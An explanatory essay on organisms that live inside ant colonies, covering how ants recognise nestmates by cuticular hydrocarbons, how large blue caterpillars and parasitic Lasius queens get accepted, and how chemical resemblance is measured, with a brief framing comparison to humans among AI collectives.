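# Outsiders that live in ant colonies, and what they suggest about humans among AI collectives

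## Ant colonies, the outsiders in them and how members are recognised

In an ant colony, one or a few queens lay the eggs, and the workers, all female, gather food, nurse the young and defend the nest. The workers attack most animals that try to enter, but beetles, crickets, caterpillars, mites and foreign ants still live inside ant nests, some for their whole lives. Ants also guard aphids on plants and drink their sugary waste, called honeydew, and some ant species grow a fungus in the nest and eat it.

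A myrmecophile, from the Greek for "ant lover", is an organism that depends on ants for at least part of its life. *Myrmecophiles* (Kronauer and Pierce, 2011) uses the word in this broad sense and extends it to aphids and to the fungi that ants cultivate. A guest is any outsider that lives in an ant nest, whether it harms the colony, helps it or hardly affects it. The host is the ant species or colony that the guest lives with.

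Researchers have long studied ant guests, outsiders that live in ant colonies even though the ants could easily kill them. Humans might one day hold a comparable place among AI collectives, meaning large numbers of AI agents that interact and coordinate mainly with one another. Whether the comparison is a good one depends on how the guests survive among the ants.

### What a nest holds for an outsider

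The first thing an ant colony offers outsiders is food. *Myrmecophily in beetles (Coleoptera)* (Parker, 2016) lists three sources: the food that ants harvest or cultivate, their refuse, and their brood (eggs, larvae and pupae), most of which cannot move away. Workers feed, clean and carry the brood, so an outsider that they mistake for a larva gets the same care.

The nest also shelters its guests. *Studies of Laboulbeniales on Myrmica ants (III)*, a paper on a fungus that grows on ants and their guests, lists a stable microclimate, protection from predators and protection from most microbes among the benefits, since the ants' joint defences against disease work for everyone in the nest. *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts* (von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues, 2021) is more careful and says only that guests "supposedly" have protection from their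 enemies. Erich Wasmann, the Jesuit priest and entomologist whose work founded the field, expressed no such doubt in 1895, writing that the company of an animal's most terrifying enemies "guarantees powerful protection and richly laden tables" (translated in *Chemical and behavioral integration of army ant-associated rove beetles*).

Biologists often call an ant colony a superorganism, because its members divide reproduction and labour so fully that the colony acts in many ways as one organism. Most workers never reproduce. They pass on their genes by helping to raise close relatives, so a worker that dies defending the nest can still help spread its genes, a bit like a skin cell in a body. Parker uses this idea to identify what a guest parasitises. A beetle that lives off the colony's social arrangements may never injure an ant, and in that case its host is the "superorganismal" colony.

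To defend itself, such a colony has to tell members from strangers, much as an immune system has to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. *Phenotypic Plasticity of Nest-Mate Recognition Cues in Formica exsecta Ants* points out that workers in a colony of thousands or millions could hardly learn every nestmate's individual smell. A smell that all of them share is simpler, and it steers the workers' help towards their relatives. It also leaves an opening for outsiders, because a worker that goes by a shared smell does not check who the other insect is or whether it has ever done any work.

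### How ants tell members from strangers

The smell comes from a thin layer of wax containing cuticular hydrocarbons (CHCs). All insects have CHCs on their surface, and in ants they are mostly chains of 25 to 40 carbon atoms. Cells called oenocytes, typically in the abdomen, make them from fatty acids. Enzymes lengthen the fatty acid chain and then remove its acid group, and other enzymes may add double bonds or side branches. The finished hydrocarbons move to the surface and spread over the body.

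Cuticular hydrocarbons probably first served to keep the insect from drying out. If that were their only function, evolution should in theory have settled on straight chains of more than 25 carbons, according to *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems*. Insects instead carry complicated mixtures. *Cuticular hydrocarbon profiles differ between ant body parts* (Sprenger, Gerbes and colleagues, 2021) reports up to 150 compounds in a single blend. Something besides waterproofing has presumably shaped these mixtures, and in ants the obvious candidate is their second function, as a scent that marks colony membership.

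*Friends and Foes from an Ant Brain's Point of View* explains that colonies of one species have the same hydrocarbons in different proportions. Each ant makes a slightly different blend, but contact between nestmates evens out the differences. Ants transfer hydrocarbons when they lick one another and when they pass liquid food from mouth to mouth, which is called trophallaxis. The hydrocarbons collect in the postpharyngeal gland in the ant's head, mix with those of other nestmates, and go back out onto the ant's own body and onto others. Researchers call this the gestalt model of colony scent.

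Sprenger and colleagues compared the gland, legs, thorax and hind body in 17 ant species and found that the blend differs from one part to another, whereas the simple form of the model implies that an ant smells the same all over. Ants can apparently recognise each other without using the whole blend. *Learning Distinct Chemical Labels of Nestmates in Ants* distinguishes the colony odour, which is everything on the surface, from the "label", which is only the set of compounds that ants use for recognition. Which compounds make up the label is not fully settled. *Cuticular Lipids as a Cross-Talk among Ants, Plants and Butterflies* favours branched molecules over straight chains, because nearly every insect has the straight ones, and cites work by Greene and Gordon in which a recognition response required at least two chemical classes together.

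Molecules this heavy barely evaporate, so to smell them an ant has to touch the other insect with its antennae or come very close. The antennae carry several types of sense organ. One type, which only females have, holds the nerve cells that respond to CHCs, according to *Cuticular hydrocarbon reception by sensory neurons in basiconic sensilla*. The ant then compares this smell with a recognition template, its stored version of how nestmates smell.

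*Learning Distinct Chemical Labels* treats the template as a representation in the brain, which leaves room for learning, whereas *Cuticular Lipids* describes an ant that compares others with its own scent. Evidence from slave-making ants is compatible with either account. *The topology and drivers of ant-symbiont networks across Europe* (Parmentier, de Laender and Bonte, 2020) describes how these ants steal pupae from other species, and how the workers that emerge do most of the tasks in the thieves' colony. These workers evidently accept ants of another species as nestmates, which hints at learning, but they would also take on the thieves' scent by contact, so they could be comparing the thieves with their own scent.

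No two ants smell exactly alike, so a worker that accepted only a perfect match would attack its own nestmates. Instead, each worker has an acceptance threshold, which is how far another insect's scent may differ from the template before the worker attacks. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but leads to more attacks on nestmates, so its level depends on how much each kind of mistake harms the colony. An outsider only has to smell close enough to the template for an ant to accept it. Ants may judge that similarity differently from a chemist comparing two extracts.

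### Who the outsiders are

The best records come from Europe. Parmentier and colleagues reviewed 269 publications and found 722 multicellular species there that live in or near ant nests and cannot live without ants. They use "myrmecophile" more narrowly than Kronauer and Pierce do, to mean arthropods that live with ants and give nothing back. That definition covers the first three rows below.

| Kind | How it lives | Species in Europe |
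| --- | --- | --- |
| Unspecialised myrmecophiles | Much like their free-living relatives; ants may attack them | 413 |
| Specialised myrmecophiles | Ants groom, feed or carry them | 89 |
| Parasitoids | Wasps and flies whose larvae grow at the expense of an ant or larva and kill it | 33 |
| Tended insects | Give honeydew and get protection, mostly outside the nest | 80 |
| Parasitic ants | Exploit the colony of another ant species | 71 |
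| Parasitic worms | Live inside the ants' bodies | 22 |
| Fungi | 13 parasites and one helpful species | 14 |

For the question of how an outsider makes its living, it helps to sort them a little differently. Scavengers eat refuse, dead ants and leftovers. Brood predators eat the eggs, larvae or pupae, as scarab beetles of the genus *Cremastocheilus* do. Fed guests get their food from the workers, often by trophallaxis. (The mite *Antennophorus*, which Parker mentions, siphons off the liquid while one worker is passing it to another.)

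Parasitic ants exploit the labour of a host colony. They make up more than 400 of the roughly 14,000 known ant species and have evolved at least 91 separate times, according to *The rediscovery of the putative ant social parasite Manica parasitica*. Some build a nest inside the host's nest but raise their own brood. In others, the queen takes over a host colony and uses its workers to raise her first daughters, who gradually replace the host workers. Slave-makers start the same way and then keep raiding for pupae. Inquilines live permanently in the host's nest and usually have few or no workers of their own, so nearly all their offspring are new queens and males.

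Two further kinds of outsider provide the ants with food. Tended insects, such as aphids, scale insects and some caterpillars, supply a sugary liquid, while farmed fungi are eaten themselves. The best-known fungus farmers are the leafcutter ants of the Americas. The helpful fungus in the European count strengthens the carton that one ant species builds its nest from, and is not a crop.

Older books use terms that go back to Wasmann, who in 1894 published the first comprehensive catalogue of animals that live with ants. He listed more than 1,000 species and classed them largely by how the ants treated them. The ants persecuted synechthrans, tolerated or overlooked synoeketes, and accepted symphiles, the "true guests", into the life of the colony. Wasmann had further classes for parasites on or in the ants' bodies and for insects that supply honeydew. Later authors added what the guests eat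 to these definitions. *Myrmecophiles* (Danoff-Burg, 2008) describes symphiles as usually getting all their food from their hosts, by regurgitation or grooming, while synoeketes use what is in the nest and leave the ants alone.

How ants treat a guest doesn't always match what it eats. Two small, quick rove beetles, *Amidobia talpa* and *Oxypoda haemorrhoa*, look like synoeketes because they feed on debris or on other animals in the nest and their hosts probably overlook them. But they will also readily eat ant larvae, a habit that *Comparative larval ultramorphology of some myrmecophilous Aleocharinae (Coleoptera, Staphylinidae)* describes as typical of synechthrans. *Taxonomic recovery of the ant cricket Myrmecophilus albicinctus from M. americanus* reports that the ant cricket *Myrmecophilus americanus* helps itself to food in the nest and also takes it from the workers' mouths. Parker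 prefers a simpler distinction between integrated guests, which the ants treat without aggression, and non-integrated ones, but adds that a species may meet hostility when it enters a nest and be accepted later.

Biologists don't know how many species live with ants. *Community Sampling and Integrative Taxonomy Reveal New Species and Host Specificity* gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 arthropod species in over 100 families, and Parker uses the low figure. Part of the gap may come from what people count. Mites alone could match or outnumber the beetles, but Parker argues that most of them merely ride on ants or live on their bodies, as mites do on nearly every land arthropod. The rest of the gap is due to a lack of knowledge. Even in Europe, 39% of the species that Parmentier and colleagues list have only one known host, which they attribute in many cases to limited sampling. In the tropics,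 von Beeren and colleagues counted 62 guest species in a single Costa Rican population of *Eciton* army ants.

These species come from surprisingly few groups. By Parker's count, 17 of the 19 orders of insects and their close relatives with 5,000 species or fewer have no guests at all. Beetles have evolved living with ants more often than any other order. There are many beetle species, but Parker also thinks beetles were more likely to evolve this way of life because most of them already crawled around in the same places as ants.

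The animals that only look like ants are largely a separate group. Birds and wasps that hunt by sight tend to avoid ants, which are aggressive or taste bad, so a spider shaped like an ant is safer from these predators. McIver and Stonedahl (2008), in *Myrmecomorphy*, count more than 2,000 species that mimic ants in form and behaviour, with at least 70 separate origins, 15 of them in spiders. Some jumping spiders wave their front legs like antennae. Looking like an ant should be of little use in a dark nest, where ants rely on scent and touch, and many guests look much like their free-living relatives. Certain rove beetles that live with army ants do look like ants, with narrow waists, long legs and elbowed antennae. The workers ignore or groom them, but it is uncertain whether the beetles' shape is the reason.

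For an animal that lives in the nest, the problems come in roughly this order:

1. It has to get in, past workers that attack strangers.
2. It has to carry a scent that falls within the threshold, or too little scent for the ants to notice.
3. It has to give the right signals in other ways, by sound, touch or secretions.
4. It has to get food, from the stores, the brood or the workers themselves.
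5. It has to survive the times when the ants do detect it.
6. If it manages all this very well, it may lose the ability to live anywhere else.

Aphids and farmed fungi face a shorter list, because ants keep them for what they provide.

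## Getting into the nest

Outsiders get into ant nests in three main ways. Ants carry some in, usually as eggs or larvae. Others sneak in on foot or ride in on an ant's body. The queens of some parasitic ants walk into a foreign colony, get rid of its queen and take her place.

### Carried in by the ants

The large blues are butterflies of the genus *Phengaris*, which older papers call *Maculinea*. Their caterpillars start out on a plant and finish growing in the nests of red ants of the genus *Myrmica*. Most of what follows concerns the Alcon blue, *P. alcon*, and its close relative *P. rebeli*. (Biologists disagree about where one species ends and the other begins.)

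The female *P. rebeli* butterfly lays her eggs on a gentian. *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants* (Casacci, Schönrogge and colleagues, 2019) describes how the caterpillar develops from there. It hatches after about four days and feeds on the gentian for another 10 to 14. After its third moult it drops to the ground, with about 98% of its final weight still to gain in the nest. A *Myrmica* worker finds it and carries it home, where it ends up among the brood. Workers feed it there, and it stays for 11 or 23 months. It then pupates in one of the upper chambers, and the butterfly leaves through the ants' galleries.

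The worker apparently mistakes the caterpillar for an ant larva. Before any ant has touched it, the caterpillar makes a simple blend of hydrocarbons that weakly resembles the scent of *Myrmica* ants in general. A weak resemblance can be enough, because ants are more lenient with brood than with adults. Tartally, Somogyi and colleagues (2020), in *Host Ant Change of a Socially Parasitic Butterfly (Phengaris alcon)*, note that ant colonies are known to accept unfamiliar brood, and that *Myrmica* colonies seem especially ready to do so. Accepting foreign larvae benefits the colony if they grow up to work for it, which a caterpillar never does. Sounds may help too. Linke, Matos-Maraví and colleagues (2026), in *The genome sequence of the Alcon Blue, Phengaris alcon*, think it likely that rhythmic signals from both the caterpillar and the ants make adoption easier.

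To be carried in, a caterpillar has to land where the right ants will find it. *Myrmica* workers forage only about two metres from the nest, and the butterfly does not reliably choose a plant near the right nest. Thomas (2002) notes that each large blue typically survives with only one *Myrmica* species, but lays its eggs across the overlapping territories of three to five *Myrmica* species and several other ants.

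Casacci and colleagues measured the butterfly's losses from this. At six Italian sites they dug up 186 *Myrmica* nests close to gentians and found 137 full-grown caterpillars or pupae in 52 of the nests. Because they had not watched the adoptions, they assumed that each ant species had carried in the same share of the caterpillars as the share of eggs near its nests. Earlier fieldwork supports this assumption. At one site 53% of the eggs were beside nests of *M. scabrinodis*, and at another 45%. They found no surviving caterpillars in that species' nests at any site.

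The caterpillars probably did get into those nests. Casacci and colleagues explain that foragers of any *Myrmica* species will pick up a *P. rebeli* caterpillar because they discriminate poorly. The nurses inside are stricter. Inside the nest, the caterpillar also starts to make a more complex blend, which helps it fit in with its proper host but marks it as an intruder to other species. In the wrong nest, the nurses eventually kill or throw out most or all of the caterpillars.

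The caterpillars' survival seems to depend on the ants' local scent as well as their species. At the Campitello site, the scent of *M. sabuleti* was fairly close to that of the caterpillars, which survived about as well with this ant as with their most common host, *M. schencki*. At Col di Tenda, *M. sabuleti* smelled quite different, and no caterpillar survived in its nests. Across all the sites, the chemical distance between caterpillars and workers explained about 29% of the variation in estimated survival. That is a substantial effect for one variable in a field study, but other influences, such as sound, could account for much of the remaining variation. Food may also matter, because well-fed colonies of the wrong species sometimes tolerate caterpillars.

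### The Danish arms race

If a colony loses brood when it takes in caterpillars, ants whose scent differs from the caterpillars' should do better, and so should caterpillars whose scent changes to match. David Nash and colleagues looked for signs of such an arms race in Denmark, in a study published in *Science* in 2008. The Alcon blue butterfly has two host ants there, *Myrmica rubra* and *Myrmica ruginodis*.

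They found that the more closely a caterpillar's hydrocarbons matched those of the host's larvae, the faster the ants adopted it. Tartally and colleagues, including Nash, report that this held even across populations. National Geographic's *Evolutionary arms race turns ants into babysitters for Alcon blue butterflies* describes a closer match as raising the chance of adoption, but the other accounts of the study mention speed. Speed probably matters in itself, because a caterpillar on the ground can dry out or be eaten.

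This partly conflicts with the Italian account, in which foragers pick up nearly any caterpillar and most selection happens inside the nest. Both could be true if a poor match only delays adoption. The two groups also measured different things. Casacci and colleagues compared the caterpillars with adult workers, but an ant that mistakes a caterpillar for brood is presumably comparing it with larvae, which have their own scent.

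The match can be local to a site. *Adoption of parasitic Maculinea alcon caterpillars* (2001) compared how quickly three *Myrmica* species adopted caterpillars from three populations. Two of the populations used a single host species, and local colonies of that species adopted their caterpillars fastest. This advantage disappeared with ants from the other sites. The third population used both *M. rubra* and *M. ruginodis*, and its caterpillars took about ten times as long to be adopted. Caterpillars that can use two host species may therefore be less easily adopted by either, although one such population can't establish that.

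The two Danish hosts had responded differently to the butterfly. In *M. rubra*, populations that lived with the butterfly differed clearly from one another in scent, while those without it smelled much the same. In *M. ruginodis*, all the populations smelled alike, with or without the butterfly.

Nash's explanation is about how the ants breed. New *M. rubra* colonies tend to split off from old ones and stay nearby, so neighbouring colonies are closely related, and the queens mate with local males. A change in the ants' scent that makes caterpillars easier to spot can therefore build up in one meadow. *M. ruginodis* queens disperse more widely and often mate with males from places where the butterfly doesn't occur, so gene flow from those places keeps diluting any local defence.

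The *M. rubra* populations without butterflies had mostly not drifted apart, which suggests that local breeding alone doesn't explain the differences among those with butterflies. The exception is at least one site without butterflies where *M. rubra* had an unusual scent. Nash thinks that these ants won the arms race and the butterfly stopped using them as hosts. That is possible, but present-day scents can't rule out that the ants there changed for some other reason.

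In *Study observes co-evolutionary arms race between caterpillar and ant*, a report by CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, Nash also suggested that *M. ruginodis* serves the butterfly as a refuge. He said the butterfly might suppress *M. rubra* in an area until it is too rare to be worth exploiting, then live off *M. ruginodis* while *M. rubra* recovers. He added that his group had not yet demonstrated this.

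### After the first adoption

Adoption is risky even with a suitable host. Tartally and colleagues gave 367 Alcon blue caterpillars to laboratory colonies of *M. sabuleti* and *M. scabrinodis*, both hosts where the caterpillars came from. (*M. scabrinodis* is deadly to *P. rebeli* in Italy but is a normal host for many Alcon blues.) Of the 367 caterpillars, 224 were still alive by early October. Most of the deaths came within a day of introduction.

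A second adoption went better. The researchers put two caterpillars in a tube and released 50 workers of the other host species nearby. These workers moved in with the caterpillars in 38 of 40 trials. When six of the original nurses stayed to guard the tube, the newcomers still took over in 25 of 40 trials. When ants of either species were present, both caterpillars survived the 20-day test in nearly three-quarters of the trials. In the three trials where no ants tended them, all the caterpillars died.

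So a caterpillar can end up in a new colony without moving, when its hosts move out or lose their nest to other ants. This may be common. Tartally and colleagues cite an estimate that 68% of *M. sabuleti* nests containing another large blue, *P. arion*, changed occupants between late summer and the following summer. Their result may not apply to every pair of ant species, because the two they used are closely related and smell similar.

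The Alcon blue can survive only where gentians grow among enough *Myrmica* nests. It is now Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered in 21 of 28 European countries. Linke and colleagues report that it has declined by 99% in Belgium since 2013, which they attribute mainly to extreme weather and shifts in the timing of the seasons.

Ants can also adopt adult insects. The rove beetle *Lomechusoides strumosus* produces compounds that calm the ants and prompt them to take it in, according to Hölldobler, Kwapich and Haight's *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Lomechusoides strumosus* (2018).

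### Slipping in

Many guests can get into a nest without ants mistaking them for larvae. Some beetles get in largely because their mother lays her eggs in the right place. *The Role of Red Wood Ants (Formica rufa Species Group)* gives the example of *Clytra laeviuscula*, a leaf beetle that feeds on willows as an adult and lays its eggs near the nests or trails of wood ants. The ants carry the eggs inside, but the larva does not live as a member of the brood. It eats refuse and builds a case of soil and secretions that protects it from the ants' jaws. The copper chafer, *Potosia cuprea*, also often lays its eggs close to ant nests. Its larvae are found in the nests and in the rubbish heaps outside, so getting into the nest may not matter much for this beetle.

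The hoverfly *Microdon myrmicae* lives as a larva in *Myrmica* nests and eats the brood. Its later larval stages are domed, with a tough skin and a flat underside that sticks to the ground. The youngest stage lacks most of this protection. *The genome sequence of the Bog Ant Fly, Microdon myrmicae* (Wolton, Bollepogu Raja and Antoniolli, 2025) describes it as flatter, more mobile and much more delicate, which makes it more likely to dry out or be eaten by predators.

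A guest that rides on an ant doesn't have to find the nest itself. The small beetle *Nymphister kronaueri* clamps its jaws around the waist of an army ant worker and travels with her. Army ants have no permanent nest and regularly move the whole colony, so a guest that could not keep up would lose its hosts. This method fails if the guest loses its grip or the ant removes it.

Other guests walk into the nest among the ants. The rove beetle *Sceptobius lativentris*, for instance, can follow its host ants' scent trails. Walking among ants takes either a good disguise or quick reactions. Rove beetles of the genus *Tetradonia*, which live with army ants, rely on the latter. They are small and fast, and they hide in crevices. In tests by von Beeren and colleagues, the ants still regularly attacked them. The researchers suspect that a sudden dash for safety, the beetles' main defence, may itself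 provoke attacks.

A guest that slips in doesn't need to resemble its hosts as closely as a large blue caterpillar does, and it can often live with more than one kind of ant. But it gets no care from the workers and has to keep avoiding them for as long as it stays.

### Replacing the queen

After mating, a young ant queen normally founds a colony alone, and few queens survive long enough to raise their first workers. A parasitic queen that takes over a host colony has workers from the start. Biologists call her a temporary social parasite because the parasitism ends when the host workers eventually die out, with no host queen left to replace them.

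The hard part is getting rid of the host queen, whom the workers guard especially closely. In several species the intruder bites off the queen's head. Two parasitic species of the genus *Lasius* instead get the workers to kill their own mother, as Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka reported in *Current Biology* in November 2025.

Shimada and Tanaka are ant enthusiasts who observed the takeovers in captive colonies. Takasuka, a biologist at Kyushu University, studies parasitic wasps. He says in Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius* (2026) that he did none of the experiments himself and helped to write them up because he thought it would be a loss if nobody recorded them formally. Weisberger, in *Scientists uncover an ant assassination scheme that helps a parasitic queen rise*, describes one takeover for each parasitic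 species:

| | *Lasius orientalis* | *Lasius umbratus* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host species | *Lasius flavus* | *Lasius japonicus* |
| Observer | Shimada | Tanaka |
| Takeovers described | 1 | 1 |
| Times the intruder sprayed the host queen | 16 | 2 |
| Time until the host queen died | 4 days | Half a day |

Before releasing each parasitic queen, the experimenters kept her with a few host workers and cocoons so that she would take on their scent. Takasuka calls this treatment crucial. It imitates something parasitic queens do in nature. Daniel Kronauer, a biologist who was not involved in the study, says in Live Science's *'Nothing but a nightmare'* that such queens can sometimes be seen outside host nests, chewing on workers and grooming themselves with the workers' chemicals. Tanaka's *L. umbratus* queen also seized a worker and rubbed it over her body. Tomma (2025) writes in *Watch an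 invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother* that no one yet knows how *L. orientalis* gets the scent in the wild.

Both queens then walked into the host colony on their own. Most workers ignored them, and some even fed them mouth to mouth. When a worker attacked the *L. orientalis* queen, she flicked it away. After some hours she found the host queen, bent her abdomen forward, sprayed the host queen with fluid and quickly retreated. Some workers attacked their queen at once.

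The *L. orientalis* queen came back and sprayed 15 more times over the next 20 hours. (Some accounts count only these, so they give a total of 15 sprays.) The attacks grew fiercer each time. In both colonies, the workers eventually cut their own queen to pieces.

The workers then accepted the intruder. The *L. orientalis* queen began to lay eggs after about ten days, and Tomma reports that her first 300 offspring had emerged after three months. After about a year she had about 3,000 workers, and no host workers were left. The *L. umbratus* takeover also ended with only the parasite's species in the colony. According to Kronauer, a parasitic queen no longer needs to collect scent from workers at this stage, because they constantly climb over her and she takes on the colony's smell.

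Two takeovers are a small sample, and the experimenters helped both intruders acquire the scent beforehand. Still, the workers' behaviour is unlikely to be a fluke. Records from the early 1900s already mention *Lasius* workers killing their own queen, and Shimada had seen it happen after an *L. umbratus* intrusion about 20 years before the paper. The spraying is the new finding. The attacks intensified after each spray, which is good evidence that the fluid triggered them. Kyushu University's *社会寄生性ケアリ2種はホストワーカーに実母である女王の殺害を強要する* (2025), the Japanese press release on the study, concludes from the same pattern that the workers' attacks, rather than the fluid itself, killed the queen.

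How the fluid affects the workers is less clear. It is probably formic acid, which many ants spray at enemies, but the team has not analysed it. Takasuka thinks that it wipes out the host queen's smell. Kronauer suggests that it works as an alarm, because ants that spray an intruder also alert their nestmates to it. On either account, nestmates should also have attacked any workers that the spray hit. Shimada noticed that they did not, although he only presumed that the fluid had hit some workers. Gizmodo's *This Parasitic Ant Uses Mystery Goo to Turn Colonies Against Their Queen* quotes his blog post, in which he wondered whether the fluid had some other unknown property. Takasuka says in Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide* that testing synthetic formic acid on its own would help to settle this.

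An intruding queen is probably safer getting the workers to kill their queen than fighting her, but the intruder can still fail. Some workers bit the *L. orientalis* queen after she sprayed. Christine Johnson, an ant biologist who wasn't involved in the study, warns that a colony may accept a new queen and still refuse to raise her young.

Social parasitism evolved separately in the two parasites' branches of *Lasius*, so the spraying probably did too. *L. reginae*, a parasite from the same branch as *L. umbratus*, throttles the host queen instead. For most temporary parasites, nobody knows how the host queen dies.

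### Slave-makers and inquilines

A temporary parasite needs host workers only until her own daughters can take over. Slave-making ants always need host workers, and with the original host queen gone, they would run out within a generation. They replace the workers by raiding other nests for pupae, so the parasites carry the hosts into their own nest. A slave-making colony has to break into nests repeatedly and can do so by force, whereas the founding queen of a temporary parasite is alone and has to go unnoticed.

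Most inquilines leave the host queen alive because she produces the workers that raise their young. Without her the colony would die out, as inquilines have too few workers of their own to replace the host's. An inquiline queen has to be accepted alongside the resident queen and stay accepted for the rest of her life. Her position is similar to that of a caterpillar or beetle living in the nest, although she is an ant herself.

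### Why parasitic ants resemble their hosts

All four ants in the queen-killing study belong to the genus *Lasius*. This fits Emery's rule, which holds that parasitic ants tend to be close relatives of their hosts. *Nylanderia deceptrix sp. n* distinguishes this loose form of the rule from a strict one, in which parasite and host must be each other's closest relatives. The strict form would mean that the parasite split off directly from its host.

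The loose form of Emery's rule holds up well for inquilines. In *Multi-queen breeding is associated with the origin of inquiline social parasitism*, Dahan and Rabeling (2022) count about 100 inquiline ant species, with at least 40 separate origins, and report that they tend to be closely related to their hosts. So many origins make it hard to attribute the pattern to one unusual group of ants.

The strict form of Emery's rule does not hold for parasitic ants in general. *L. umbratus* belongs to a group of parasitic *Lasius* species, so its closest relatives are probably other parasites rather than its host. Another temporary parasite, *Polyrhachis lamellidens*, has a host from a different genus, the carpenter ant *Camponotus japonicus*. *Genome assembly of the temporary socially parasitic spiny ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* includes the genomes of both species. Lopez-Osorio, Perrard and colleagues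 (2015), in *Phylogenetic tests reject Emery's rule in the evolution of social parasitism*, tested the rule on yellowjackets and hornets using 12 gene fragments and rejected it for these wasps.

Two compatible explanations for the loose rule seem plausible. A close relative starts out with much the same scent, brood and signals as its host, so it has less to imitate. Some inquilines may also descend from cheats within the host species. In a colony with several queens, one queen can lay eggs that become new queens and males, and leave the other queens to produce the workers. If her descendants keep doing this and stop breeding with the rest, they become a separate parasitic species. This origin would explain the association between inquilines and colonies with several queens, but the association could also arise because such colonies are easier for a parasite to exploit.

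## Carrying the colony's scent

Guests get past the workers' scent checks in three main ways. Some make the host's hydrocarbons themselves, and others take them from the ants or the nest. A few carry so little scent that the ants find almost nothing to reject.

Biologists use different names for these strategies. Many say "mimicry" when the guest makes the compounds and "camouflage" when it takes them from the host. *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues, 2011) uses "chemical mimicry" for both, which is convenient because nobody knows where most guests' scent comes from. Neupert (2018) adds another strategy, "weaponry", for substances that confuse, suppress or appease the host, which presumably include the fluid that parasitic *Lasius* queens spray.

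### What each strategy costs

A guest that makes its own scent, as the large blue caterpillars do, has a suitable one when it arrives and keeps it while away from the ants. But it needs the right enzymes and has to produce the compounds in roughly the right proportions, which is harder if the host's blend is complicated or the guest is only distantly related to ants. A colony's scent also changes with its food, its nest material and the season, so a guest could hardly inherit the current scent of one colony, only the ability to make the general scent of a host species. Making the scent therefore works best where the ants are lenient, as they are with brood. It fails when the guest ends up with the wrong ant species, as many *P. rebeli* caterpillars do.

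A guest that rubs against the ants, licks them or eats them gets the colony's current blend without needing the enzymes to make it. It can also live with hosts that smell quite different from one another. According to Lenoir (2013), taking the scent is more common than making it. But the scent wears off, so the guest has to keep touching animals that could kill it. If it moves to another colony, it arrives smelling of the old one and has to get close to the new ants before it smells right to them.

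Carrying very little scent is called chemical insignificance. In *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts*, Lorenzi (2021) applies the term both to guests with only traces of hydrocarbons and to guests whose hydrocarbons are mainly kinds the host does not use for recognition. Newly emerged ant workers also have little scent, and Lenoir notes that foreign colonies accept them during their first hours. Since a guest with little scent doesn't smell of any particular colony, it should be able to change colonies, or even host species, fairly easily. It is still at risk if the ants notice it in some other way.

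Chemical insignificance probably makes an insect lose water faster, because hydrocarbons also keep it from drying out. Lorenzi looked for signs of this in a paper wasp, *Polistes atrimandibularis*, which takes over the nests of another wasp. It arrives with about a fifth as much hydrocarbon as its host, and its levels stay low for the rest of the season. Lorenzi analysed 89 hours of video from 45 nests and compared each parasite with the host female on the same nest. The parasites were less active, spent more time at the nest and rested more on its shaded back. Dominance might explain the lower activity, but it is a weaker explanation for the preference for shade, because dominant females normally rest on the sunny front. The evidence is only a correlation, and nobody measured how fast the wasps dried out. A guest in a damp underground nest may well lose less water than a wasp on a sunlit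 rock.

According to Hefetz (2026), in *Independent Evolution of Linear and Branched Cuticular Hydrocarbons in Ants*, straight-chain hydrocarbons mainly hold water in, whereas branched ones mainly carry information and make the layer less waterproof. So a guest could also, in principle, become chemically insignificant with less risk of drying out, by keeping the straight chains and losing most of the rest. The parasitic ant *Acromyrmex insinuator* seems to do something like this. *Chemical disguise of myrmecophilous cockroaches and its implications for understanding nestmate recognition* (Nehring, Dani and colleagues, 2016) notes that it has less hydrocarbon overall than its host but a relatively large amount of straight chains.

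Some guests change strategy. Queens of the slave-making ant *Polyergus rufescens* carry only traces of hydrocarbons before they invade a host nest. Once established, they carry more, in a blend that matches the host's. To Lorenzi, this suggests that having little scent helps an intruder get in but is a disadvantage in the long run.

### Measuring a resemblance

To compare a guest with its host, researchers wash the wax off each animal with a solvent. A gas chromatograph then separates the compounds and measures how much of each there is. Researchers usually convert the amounts to percentages, and many of them then calculate the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity:

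dissimilarity = Σ|x − y| / Σ(x + y)

Here x is the amount of a compound on one animal and y is the amount on the other. The formula adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and divides by everything on both animals together. Two identical blends score 0, and two blends with no compound in common score 1. An invented example with five compounds, in percent, looks like this:

| Compound | Ant | Guest A | Guest B |
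| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 31 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Guest A differs from the ant by 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4 points. Each blend adds up to 100, so the dissimilarity is 4/200 = 0.02. Guest B differs by 10 + 10 + 5 + 0 + 15 = 40 points and scores 40/200 = 0.20. (Many papers give the similarity instead, which is 1 minus this number.)

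The score ignores some things that may matter to an ant. Guest B carries a fifth compound that the ant doesn't have, but a guest with 60, 10, 20, 10 and 0 percent would also score 0.20 without any foreign compound. The score compares percentages and ignores the total amount of wax, so a guest with a hundredth of the ant's wax in the same proportions scores a perfect 0. The formula also counts every compound, whether or not the ants use it for recognition.

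Parmentier, Gaju-Ricart and colleagues (2022), in *Chemical and behavioural strategies along the spectrum of host specificity*, compared silverfish with the ants they lived with in Spain, France and Belgium. Silverfish are small, wingless insects, and many species live in ant nests. The table gives some of the results as dissimilarities:

| Silverfish | Host ants | Silverfish and host | Two workers from one colony |
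| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Tricholepisma indalicum* | *Camponotus* | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| *Neoasterolepisma lusitanum* | *Messor* | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| *Neoasterolepisma spectabile* | *Messor* | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| *Neoasterolepisma curtiseta* | *Camponotus* | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| *Atelura formicaria* | *Lasius* | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| *Lepisma saccharinum* | *Formica* | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Even nestmates don't score 0, and the best-matching silverfish are about as far from their hosts as the invented guest B. *Atelura formicaria* matches its host badly, but it probably relies on chemical insignificance, since it has less than a two-hundredth as much hydrocarbon for its weight as *N. curtiseta*.

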